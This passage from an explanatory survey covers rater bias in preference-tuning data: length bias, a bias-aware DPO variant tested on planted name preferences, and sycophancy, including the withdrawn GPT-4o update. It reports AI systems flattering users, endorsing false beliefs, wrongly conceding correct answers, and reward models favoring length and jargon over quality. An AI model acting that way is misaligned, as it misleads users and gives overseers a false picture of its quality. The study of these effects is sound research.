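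Suppose the model scores two answers equally and the rater's bias toward longer answers is 1. DPO would weight a vote for either answer at 0.50. BA-DPO weights the vote at 0.27 if the rater chose the longer answer and 0.73 if the rater chose the shorter one. A rater with this bias chooses the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time. The more frequent but lower-weighted votes for longer answers therefore cancel the less frequent but higher-weighted votes for shorter ones, and the model learns nothing about length from such pairs.

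This only works if the estimate of the bias is right, and votes alone cannot provide one.

### What the votes cannot determine

Take two raters who compare many pairs of answers that are equally good apart from their length. Rater 1 chooses the longer answer 88% of the time and Rater 2 chooses it 73% of the time. In log-odds, the score difference that produces a given share of votes in the Bradley-Terry model, these shares are 2 and 1. At least three accounts fit:

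| True value of length | Rater 1's bias | Rater 2's bias | Rater 1 picks longer | Rater 2 picks longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 88% | 73% |

In the first account, length has no value and both raters are biased toward it, while in the last, length is so valuable that both raters undervalue it. Rater 1's bias exceeds Rater 2's by 1 in every row.

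Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If $r$ and $\theta$ fit the votes as well as possible, then so do

$$r + c\,\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_k - c \ \text{ for every rater } k$$

for any number $c$. Apart from score changes that affect both answers in a pair equally, no other solutions fit as well. The votes therefore determine the difference between any two raters' biases but not the average bias.

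The proof starts from the fact that all best-fitting solutions predict the same probability for every vote. Suppose two solutions differ in how they score a pair in which only one answer has the feature. Their predictions can match only if the bias of every rater who judged that pair differs by the same amount in the opposite direction. Those raters also judged other pairs with other people, so the same difference in bias carries over from rater to rater until it covers everyone.

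The last step requires several raters to judge the same pair, which is one advantage of having four judgments per comparison. If each pair had only one rater, a different score for that pair could explain any vote, and even estimates of the differences between raters would depend on assumptions about how scores carry over between pairs.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a related limit, which is that no method can learn the average of people's rewards from anonymous votes. Knowing which rater cast each vote lets researchers measure how each rater leans relative to the others, but not the leaning they all share.

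Relative leanings are enough to investigate whether careless raters favor length more than careful ones do. A first test could use MultiPref's timing data to check whether raters who take less time have a larger $\theta_k$. Raters cast an average of about 80 votes each on pairs that clearly differ in length, enough to estimate a leaning with a typical error of about 0.25 in log-odds. Fast raters may differ from slow ones in other ways, though, so a correlation would not prove that haste is the cause.

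### A planted preference for names

Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset with artificial biases so they could test the method where they knew the right answer. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with quality scores from GPT-4, and signed most of the answers with a name. The first names came from published lists and were typical of women or men, and of Black or white people. Four of sixty simulated raters then voted on each pair, according to the quality scores and their own biases. On average, the raters had a bias of about 1 toward women's names and about 1 toward names typical of Black people.

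The starting model used each group of names about equally often. After DPO, the probability of a woman's name was 96% in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 97% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the probability of a name typical of Black people was 99% in both. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of these shifts. With the signatures removed, a separate reward model scored BA-DPO's answers about the same as DPO's.

The votes came from the same formula that BA-DPO assumes, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a bias of that form. It does not show whether real biases follow that formula.

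One version of BA-DPO estimates a bias for each rater, and another estimates a single bias for everyone. The two versions produced almost identical language models, because a language model is not given the rater's identity. The per-rater estimates were still accurate. They correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 and 0.98, and they predicted held-out votes as well as the planted biases did.

The raters belonged to three groups of 20. All three groups favored women's names, but one leaned slightly against names typical of Black people. In pairs that differed only in whether the name was typical of a Black person, the three groups' votes for that name had log-odds of 2.30, −0.37 and 0.88. All the votes together had log-odds of 0.70, although the average bias was 1.13.

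Ferrara and colleagues attribute the gap to the groups' votes partly canceling, as opposite tastes do in the linear model, but the average of 1.13 already counts the opposing group as negative. The part of the gap that cancellation doesn't explain comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The group with the strongest bias chose the favored name about 91% of the time, so a stronger bias could add at most nine points. The opposing group's votes are close to an even split, where a small change in bias shifts many votes. Combined votes therefore understate the average bias when biases are strong and uneven. In the smaller model, BA-DPO with a single bias removed 81% of the shift for these names and 89% for women's names.

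### Training speed decides how much bias remains

The votes do not determine the average bias, so in BA-DPO it depends on the training procedure. The language model starts unchanged and the biases start at zero. Changing either could account for the raters' shared leaning, but the biases have a much higher learning rate, so they absorb most of it before the language model can.

The results depend on the settings. In single test runs with an add-on to the small model, the researchers made the language model learn four times as fast, and BA-DPO removed 72% and 55% of the two shifts instead of 93% and 84%, even though it estimated almost the same bias. On MultiPref, a version with a separate bias for each rater and no common part removed only 17% of the lengthening. Each bias changes only when its rater's votes come up, so the average bias moves too slowly.

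The developer must also know what to declare. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the gender of the names, names typical of Black people stayed at 99%, and BA-DPO removed just 28% of the shift toward women's names.

### Methods that look for disagreement

Several other methods treat raters as groups with different preferences. Group-DRO, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), trains a model to minimize its loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. This can hurt average performance, so *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) proposes mixing the average loss with the worst group's loss in DPO.

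With the three groups of simulated raters, Group-DRO removed only 4% to 18% of the shift toward the favored names. On MultiPref, where each rater was a group, it did not shorten the answers. Giving more weight to some raters cannot remove a bias that all of them share. Ferrara and colleagues also tried the reverse in a single run, moving weight away from the raters whose votes the model fit worst, as a developer might filter out unreliable raters. The answers were still about as long as DPO's.

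Mixture methods work even when the groups are not known in advance. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) trains a separate model for each hidden type of rater. It alternates between estimating each rater's type and retraining the models, much as Dawid-Skene alternates between estimating the true labels and each rater's error rates. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead learns a mixture of reward models, then tunes the language model for the group whose preferences it would otherwise satisfy least.

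Ferrara and colleagues tested their own implementation of Chidambaram and colleagues' method on the signed answers. It put 54 to 58 of the 60 raters into one type and left the preference for women's names near DPO's level. Identifying the three groups correctly would not have corrected this preference, because each group favored women's names.

### Length in real votes

For MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues called an answer long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. One answer was long in 58.7% of the judgments, and in those the longer answer got 73% of the votes, or log-odds of 0.99. The log-odds change little with the cutoff, from 0.91 at 1.25 times as many words to 1.05 at three times as many.

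They also tested two methods designed to correct for length. R-DPO comes from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), in which Park, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO can exaggerate a small preference in the labels. In Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, but a model tuned with DPO wrote answers about twice as long. R-DPO adds $\alpha$ times the difference in token count to the score difference inside the logistic function. It is therefore equivalent to BA-DPO with a single bias, toward token count, whose size the developer sets instead of estimating.

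Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, blame part of the problem on DPO itself. The score $h(y)$ is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer has more terms that can add up to a difference. Their method, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one has, and counts only those.

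The table gives the average length of each model's answers in tokens. The gap is the model's accuracy in predicting held-out votes when the answers differ clearly in length, minus its accuracy when they don't, in percentage points. A model that has learned the raters' preference for length should have a positive gap.

| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
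| Starting model | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for everyone | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, one bias per rater | 335 | 0.1 | 347 | 4.6 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 12.2 | 381 | 9.7 |

DPO made answers 96 tokens longer in the small model and 68 tokens longer in the larger one, and BA-DPO removed about half the increase. The researchers repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B-Instruct and got similar results.

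They do not explain the other half. Some of it may be useful content, and some could come from pairs in which one answer is only slightly longer, because BA-DPO treats those answers as equal in length and makes no correction.

R-DPO removed more of the added length, but its negative gap indicates that it taught the model to favor shorter answers than these raters wanted. At a stronger setting of $\alpha = 0.02$, the small model's answers shrank to 138 tokens and used markdown more often than DPO's. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes this effect, in which correcting for one cue shifts optimization pressure to another.

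In an earlier series of runs with the small model, the DPO model correctly predicted 64.0% of votes when the answers differed clearly in length, but only 52.1% when they didn't, where guessing would get 50%. It had learned mostly that these raters prefer long answers. BA-DPO reduced accuracy to 52.6% on the pairs that differed clearly in length and barely changed it on the others, at 51.6%. It removed the preference for length, but the model had learned little else from the votes.

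### Why length and not markdown?

The raters favored markdown about as strongly as length. When only one answer contained markdown, that answer won with log-odds of 0.98. Yet DPO raised the share of answers with markdown only from 58% to 62% for the small model, which is within the variation between runs, and from 56% to 57% for the larger model.

DPO's sum over tokens may not explain this, even though it gives an advantage to length but not to markdown. SamPO removes that advantage, and its answers were still longer than DPO's in the small model and about as long in the larger one.

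The linear model suggests another explanation. Only 26.4% of the judgments compare an answer with markdown to one without, less than half the share with a clear difference in length. If the two features were unrelated, their fully trained weights would be about equal, because rarer differences shrink $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ alike. But the first updates depend on $\mu$ alone, so they would increase the weight on length about 2.2 times as much as the weight on markdown. Ferrara and colleagues trained for little more than one pass over the data, so training may have ended while the weight on length was still larger.

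They adjusted the markdown rate for answer length so that a method could not lower it just by writing shorter answers. The adjustment also excludes any extra markdown that comes with DPO's longer answers.

In both models, DPO's predictions were nearly seven points more accurate on pairs where only one answer had markdown. Declaring markdown instead of length nearly eliminated this gap in the small model and roughly halved it in the larger one. But R-DPO, which penalizes only length, also turned the markdown gap negative. Answers with markdown are probably often longer, so part of the apparent preference for markdown may be a preference for length.

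### How much length counts as quality

The theorem implies that more votes from the same raters cannot show whether longer answers are better or the raters overvalue them, if all the raters lean toward length by the same amount. The developer has to choose, and Ferrara and colleagues call that choice normative. For names in a signature, an even split is an obvious target, and the researchers showed that they could reach it without votes. They trained the DPO model further on pairs of its own answers that differed only in the name, with a fixed correction in the loss. The share of women's names fell from 96% to 50%, and the share of names typical of Black people fell from 99% to 47%.

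Length has no such target. By default, BA-DPO is meant to preserve the starting model's tendencies. For MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues had first trained that model to imitate the answer that most raters chose for each pair, which was often the longer one, so it may already have part of the preference they wanted to remove.

They suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased. Setting $\theta_k = 0$ for those people would let the votes determine everyone else's bias. But choosing people who are unbiased about length requires first deciding how long a good answer should be. Two unbiased people can vote differently if one wants a quick opinion about a necklace and the other wants to weigh all the considerations.

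It is also unclear whether BA-DPO's shorter answers are better or worse than DPO's. The researchers relied on a reward model to judge quality, and in the 8B experiments its scores rose with answer length, from 4.9 for the starting model to 6.7 for SamPO. DPO scored 6.5 and BA-DPO 6.1, a difference that could be due to length alone. The study is also limited to one dataset with real raters, MultiPref, and to models with at most 8 billion parameters.

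## Sycophancy: when raters cannot check the answer

A model is sycophantic when it sacrifices accuracy to agree with the user. Suppose someone writes that sugar makes children hyperactive and asks for a comment. A sycophantic reply gives reasons why it would, while an accurate reply explains why the belief is mistaken. A rater can quickly see which reply agrees with the user, but might need to spend an hour reading studies to find out which is right. Agreement is therefore a cue, like length, and raters rely on cues more when they can't judge quality.

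Users are often right, so good answers often agree with them. Raters' preference for agreement is spurious only to the extent that they favor it even when the user is wrong.

### Which features predict the label

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. For instance, when a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The companies had tuned all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference data.

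They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. For each pair, GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison gave a value $\phi_i$ of +1, 0 or −1, and a logistic regression predicted the rater's choice from these values:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

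The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. With everything else equal, no single feature changed a 50% chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so matching the user's beliefs raises it to about 56% at most (log-odds of 0.24).

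However, "everything else equal" covers only what GPT-4 could judge. If GPT-4 missed some factual errors and most users were right, answers that agreed with the user would be more accurate on average than its labels suggest. Even if the raters were careful, the regression would then attribute some of the effect of truth to agreement, just as length gained weight in the linear model when quality was hard to see.

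A later study separated the cases in which the user was right from those in which the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model classify the user's claims and score how far each answer went along with them. They did this for Anthropic's data and two other collections. Chatbot Arena records votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment records choices by annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

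| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many pairs did not differ in agreement. Among those that did, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In Anthropic's data, much of this preference comes from valid claims, where agreeing is correct, and it nearly disappears for invalid moral claims. Some groups may contain little more than 100 pairs, so a gap of three points could be due to chance. Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, favored agreement most strongly on the moral claims that called for a correction.

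Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, its labels may favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself is rewarded. This would happen if the model couldn't tell valid claims from invalid ones, even if every label were correct.

### Misconceptions from easy to hard

Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people choose a false answer that agrees with the user. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 thought each one was to be true. The easiest level includes the belief that 5G caused the coronavirus, and the hardest includes the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each misconception they prepared three replies:

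- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right";
- a helpful correction, which explained why the user was wrong;
- a sycophantic reply, which argued persuasively that the user was right.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the helpful correction higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

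Five crowdworkers then compared the helpful correction with the sycophantic reply for each misconception. They preferred the correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not written the prompts and had no stake in the beliefs. The researchers had told them not to look anything up.

Because of that instruction, the experiment tests the effect of difficulty. Even a careful worker had to decide from the text alone whether the sun looks yellow from space. The results show that diligent raters would still make some of these errors unless they could also check facts. The experiment did not vary time, pay or attention, so it cannot show whether hurried workers chose the sycophantic reply more often than patient ones.

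It is less clear that the workers or the reward model favored agreement for its own sake. Suppose that truth adds 2 points to a reply's Bradley-Terry score when a rater can recognize it and nothing otherwise. A rater who is indifferent to agreement picks the false, agreeing reply 12% of the time when claims are easy to check and 50% of the time when they are impossible to check. If agreement adds 0.4 points, the figures are 17% and 60%. Both raters do worse as claims get harder, but only the second goes above 50%. The reward model's 45% is therefore about what we would expect from a judge that could hardly recognize the truth and gave no weight to agreement.

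The replies also differed in length and detail, which could explain the 95% figure, since it comes from comparing a paragraph of argument with a single short sentence. For the sycophantic replies, the researchers used another Anthropic reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts, but they did not do this for the helpful corrections. The choice rates therefore apply to unusually persuasive falsehoods and would probably be lower for ordinary ones. Some of the "misconceptions" are debatable, such as the belief that processed food has made diets worse, and the researchers warn that a few may be true.

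Asking more workers helps as long as most of them recognize the truth. If each of five workers independently has a 30% chance of choosing the sycophantic reply, the majority chooses it 16% of the time. At 45% per worker, the majority is wrong 41% of the time. At 55%, it is wrong 59% of the time, which is worse than asking one worker. The workers' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because all five read the same persuasive paragraph.

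In another test, the reward model picked its preferred reply from 4,096 written by a model that the researchers had told to deceive. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were sycophantic. A judge that always picked a truthful reply when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. The reward model picked truthful replies more often when the researchers put a request for factual accuracy at the start of the conversation. Difficulty was therefore not its only problem, because it must have had some information about accuracy that it was not using by default.

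### How a tilt in the labels changes the model

A modest preference for agreement in the labels can become a strong one in the tuned model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. A mixed pair has one answer of each kind. Their bias statistic is the average log-odds with which raters choose the agreeing answer $y_1$ over the correcting answer $y_0$:

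$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, a reward model will score agreeing answers higher than correcting ones by exactly $B$ on average.

Tuning then multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. This follows from the solution that DPO starts from, with $\beta$ again the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. (In the paper, $\beta$ stands for the inverse.) The odds of an agreeing answer therefore change by the factor

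$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]}$$

Sycophancy increases when this factor is greater than 1. Under a strong penalty, the factor exceeds 1 whenever $B$ is positive. Under a weak penalty, a few answers with very high scores can determine whether it does.

Suppose that the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and that all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another. The table shows how often the tuned model agrees, depending on how often raters choose the agreeing answer in mixed pairs:

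| Raters | Agreeing answer chosen | $B$ | Tuned model agrees, $\beta = 1$ | Tuned model agrees, $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor agreement | 60% | 0.41 | 27.3% | 65.5% |
| Same, with 20% of labels flipped | 56% | 0.24 | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Favor neither | 50% | 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Favor correction, with 20% of labels flipped | 44% | −0.24 | 16.4% | 7.0% |
| Favor correction | 40% | −0.41 | 14.3% | 3.2% |

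Raters who lean toward agreement by only ten points can more than triple the model's rate of agreement. As in the linear model, random errors shrink a leaning, including one toward the truth, but don't create one. With careful raters who favor correction, flipping a fifth of the labels more than doubles the sycophancy that remains at $\beta = 0.2$, from 3.2% to 7.0%. Random errors can thus leave a model more sycophantic than clean labels would, though not more than it was before tuning.

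An exception can occur when the strength of raters' preferences varies widely. Shapira and colleagues prove that $B$ can be negative even if raters choose the agreeing answer in most pairs, because a few pairs in which they strongly reject it can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer it. Random errors shrink the strongest preferences the most. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of the mixed pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, perhaps because agreeing would be dangerous there. Then $B$ is −0.09, but flipping 20% of the labels at random raises it to +0.08. This change of sign matters only if tuning is very gentle. At $\beta = 1$, the rate of agreement rises from 20% to 25% with the original labels but only to about 23% with the flipped ones, so random errors still reduce the increase.

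To see how common a positive tilt is, the researchers had three public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of several thousand prompts. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, giving it more answers to choose from raised sycophancy on the prompts with a positive tilt and lowered it on the others, as the theory predicts.

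The 30–40% figure is rough. Each set of answers came from a different instruction, so the two sets may also differ in tone or length, which the researchers did not control for. In some prompts the user suggests the correct answer, and at least one is about a favorite color, so agreeing with the user is not always a mistake. On most prompts, the reward models favored correction.

Results from Claude 2's training were mixed as well. Sharma and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased two kinds of sycophancy, including repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the model repeated such mistakes less often. The two procedures started with different models, and the effect of a reward depends on which answers the starting model tends to give. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning,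 so earlier training must have contributed.

### People who judge answers to their own questions

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. Raters may find an agreeing answer kinder to the user, or they may share the user's false belief. The second reason would matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person holds the belief. The researchers therefore conjecture that labels from prompt writers produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters.

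The difference could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who hold a false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. If the users who wrote the prompts hold the belief and label the pairs themselves, the agreeing answer wins 80% of mixed pairs and $B$ is 1.39. If strangers label them and a quarter of the strangers share the belief, it wins 50% and $B$ is zero. Nobody in this example is careless, and asking the same users again would give the same result.

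The evidence so far is suggestive. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gave higher ratings for quality and trust after talking with a sycophantic model than with a non-sycophantic one, and said they were more likely to come back. The higher ratings came from people the model had agreed with, and no independent raters judged the same answers.

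Chatbot Arena's voters, who usually judge answers to their own prompts, showed the strongest preference for agreement on invalid moral claims. The crowdworkers behind Anthropic's data, who according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues judged as if they had written the requests, showed almost no such preference on those claims. Across all claims, the more agreeable answer won equally often in both datasets. The datasets also differ in their prompts, raters and the models that wrote the answers, so a proper test of whether it matters who wrote the prompt would show the same pairs of answers to the prompt's author and to strangers.

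### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's users also rate answers to their own questions when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, trained partly on those clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

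OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

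These are separate mechanisms, and sycophancy could have increased even if the clicks had not favored agreeing answers. Suppose a starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the primary signal scores agreeing answers 0.4 points lower. At $\beta = 0.2$, tuning on that signal alone reduces agreement to 3%. If a new signal that favors neither side is given half the weight, the penalty on agreement drops to 0.2 points, and the tuned model agrees 8% of the time. If the new signal instead scores agreeing answers 0.2 points higher, the rate is 13%. OpenAI has not published the figures that would show how much each mechanism contributed.

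The clicks may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have added to the problem in combination. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports training an otherwise identical model without the clicks, which would be necessary to isolate their effect.

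How the update passed review is clearer. In a trial before the release, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. If users' approval is biased toward agreement, a model trained to win that approval will also do well in a trial that measures approval. The trial had the same weakness as checking whether raters agree with each other when they share a bias.

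### Sycophancy from neutral data

A model can also become sycophantic without any rater preferring an agreeing answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces the behavior through the training of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published the data and the intermediate versions. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in it answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected, for instance by writing "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward.

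For nearly half of the DPO pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) and a small one (Qwen3-0.6B) each answered the same prompt. The large model's answer always counted as the winner, without any judgment of the individual answers, on the assumption that it would usually be better. But the large model also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one.

The tuned model gave in 35% of the time when the researchers trained on these pairs alone, and 0.6% of the time when they swapped winners and losers. They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the tuned models gave in, where $s_C$ is how often the teacher that produced the winning answers gives in and $s_R$ is the rate for the teacher that produced the losing answers.

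The labels did not reward sycophancy. Only 4% of the full dataset is multi-turn conversations, and only 11 examples include a factual correction by the user, who was usually asking for an update to something the model had missed. When a language model was used to score every pair, 5.9% of the winning answers and 6.4% of the losing ones were found to agree with a view the user had expressed. When only one of the two answers endorsed a premise, that answer won 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true.

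A win rate of 10.6% corresponds to log-odds of −2.1, so the bias statistic of Shapira and colleagues would suggest that tuning on these data reduces sycophancy. However, their analysis fits the scores for each prompt separately, whereas real models apply what they learn from one prompt to others. In these data the preferred answer always comes from the same teacher, so a model can learn any trait that distinguishes the two teachers, even one that hardly shows in the answers.

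Blank and colleagues could not trace the sycophancy to particular pairs. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method flagged as most suspicious did not reduce it, while about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. Cleaning up individual labels would therefore do little against this source of sycophancy. Training the model only to imitate the winning answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, but six other methods that, like DPO, contrast winners with losers increased it at least as much.

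The test used only questions the models had answered correctly, so it cannot distinguish giving in to the user from a general readiness to reconsider. Several of the objections are also orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately", so a large teacher could be passing on a habit of following instructions. The study covers one form of sycophancy in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and it does not measure how much human raters add to sycophancy in datasets that use them.

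*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports another case without human raters, though the judgments in this one were biased. Google's Gemma model compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those comparisons still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

To address the teacher problem, Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers that are about equally sycophantic, for instance by letting a judge pick winning and losing answers from a large pool of models. They have some evidence that this helps. Tülu 3, another open model, was trained on pairs chosen this way, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When the researchers kept its prompts but had the two Qwen models write the answers, its sycophancy more than doubled.

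## Reward models that favor surface cues more than people do

Reward models favor some surface cues more than people do. This may be because the labels are biased, the cue is easier to learn than quality, or the reward model inherited the preference from the language model it was trained from. A model can also rely on a cue more than its labels support. For example, OLMo 3 gave in to users more often after DPO, even though its labels did not favor agreement.

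The linear model shows how scores would relate to length if a reward model only copied its training data. Its fully trained weights satisfy $\Sigma w = \frac{2}{\beta}\mu$, so the covariance between score and length across the training pairs is proportional to the average length of winners minus that of losers. If winners and losers are equally long on average, the scores are uncorrelated with length.

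### Scores that follow length too closely

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on each of their three datasets. They had a language model write eight answers to each prompt and measured how closely the reward models' scores followed answer length. They also retrained the reward models on balanced data, dropping pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one, whatever the difference in length.

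| Dataset | Longer answer wins | Correlation of score and length | Same, balanced data | Accuracy | Same, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (hired raters) | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack (upvotes) | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD (automatic labels) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

If the differences in score and length are normally distributed and the labels always follow the score, these win rates imply correlations of only 0.18, 0.30 and 0.40. Random label errors could explain part of the gap, because they pull the win rate toward 50% without changing the correlation. Error rates of 24% for Stack and 22% for RLCD would be enough to account for their gaps. WebGPT would need 39%, but two raters with that many random errors would agree only 52% of the time, which is implausibly low for hired raters. The WebGPT model therefore probably did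 favor length more than its labels did.

On RLCD, the balanced labels no longer favored length, so the linear model predicts no correlation with length, yet the correlation barely fell. However, the researchers measured it on newly written answers, and the longer ones may have contained more of what the labels reward. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left accuracy close to chance, which suggests that the model had learned little except length.

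Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual pairs during training. On most pairs, the reward model never scored one answer much higher than the other. The pairs it ordered correctly with the most confidence were overwhelmingly ones where the longer answer was preferred, and in most of its confident mistakes it had also chosen the longer answer.

### Pairs that differ in one cue

In ordinary preference pairs, differences in surface cues are mixed with differences in quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate them by using pairs that differ mainly in one cue: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

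For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Four public reward models scored the same kind of pairs. All four were trained on Skywork v0.2, which combines several preference datasets. Three commercial language models were also tested as judges.

Overall, the models preferred the altered answer in more than 60% of cases, and their choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4%. The amount of the cue had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

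The results behind these averages differ widely by cue. The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. But they chose lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers slightly less often. Only the commercial judges chose sycophantic answers much more often than people did, 75–85% of the time compared with about half.

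A reward model can favor a feature in a higher percentage of pairs than its raters do without preferring it more strongly, because the percentage counts which answer scores higher and ignores by how much. If raters choose lists 65% of the time, a model that perfectly reproduced their preferences would score the list higher in every otherwise equal pair. This cannot explain the results for length and jargon, because people preferred the plainer answer. A model that matched them would have chosen the longer or more jargon-heavy answer even less often than they did.

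The 39.4% disagreement is harder to interpret, and less reliable, than the difference in average preference. The researchers' agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three people choosing at random would score 75% on average. The judges scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, so for these cues the majority verdict on any single pair was close to arbitrary, and even an ideal reward model would often have disagreed with it.

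The training labels explain some of the cue use. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, the answer with a list was preferred 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time. The reward models favored jargon no more than their training labels did, but the new judges differed from both. Length is the cue that the reward models most likely overused. Its correlation with the training labels was similar to its correlation with the judges' choices, so the labels do not seem to have favored long answers either. The reward models may have measured quality poorly and used length as a stand-in.

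### Teaching a model to mark a cue down

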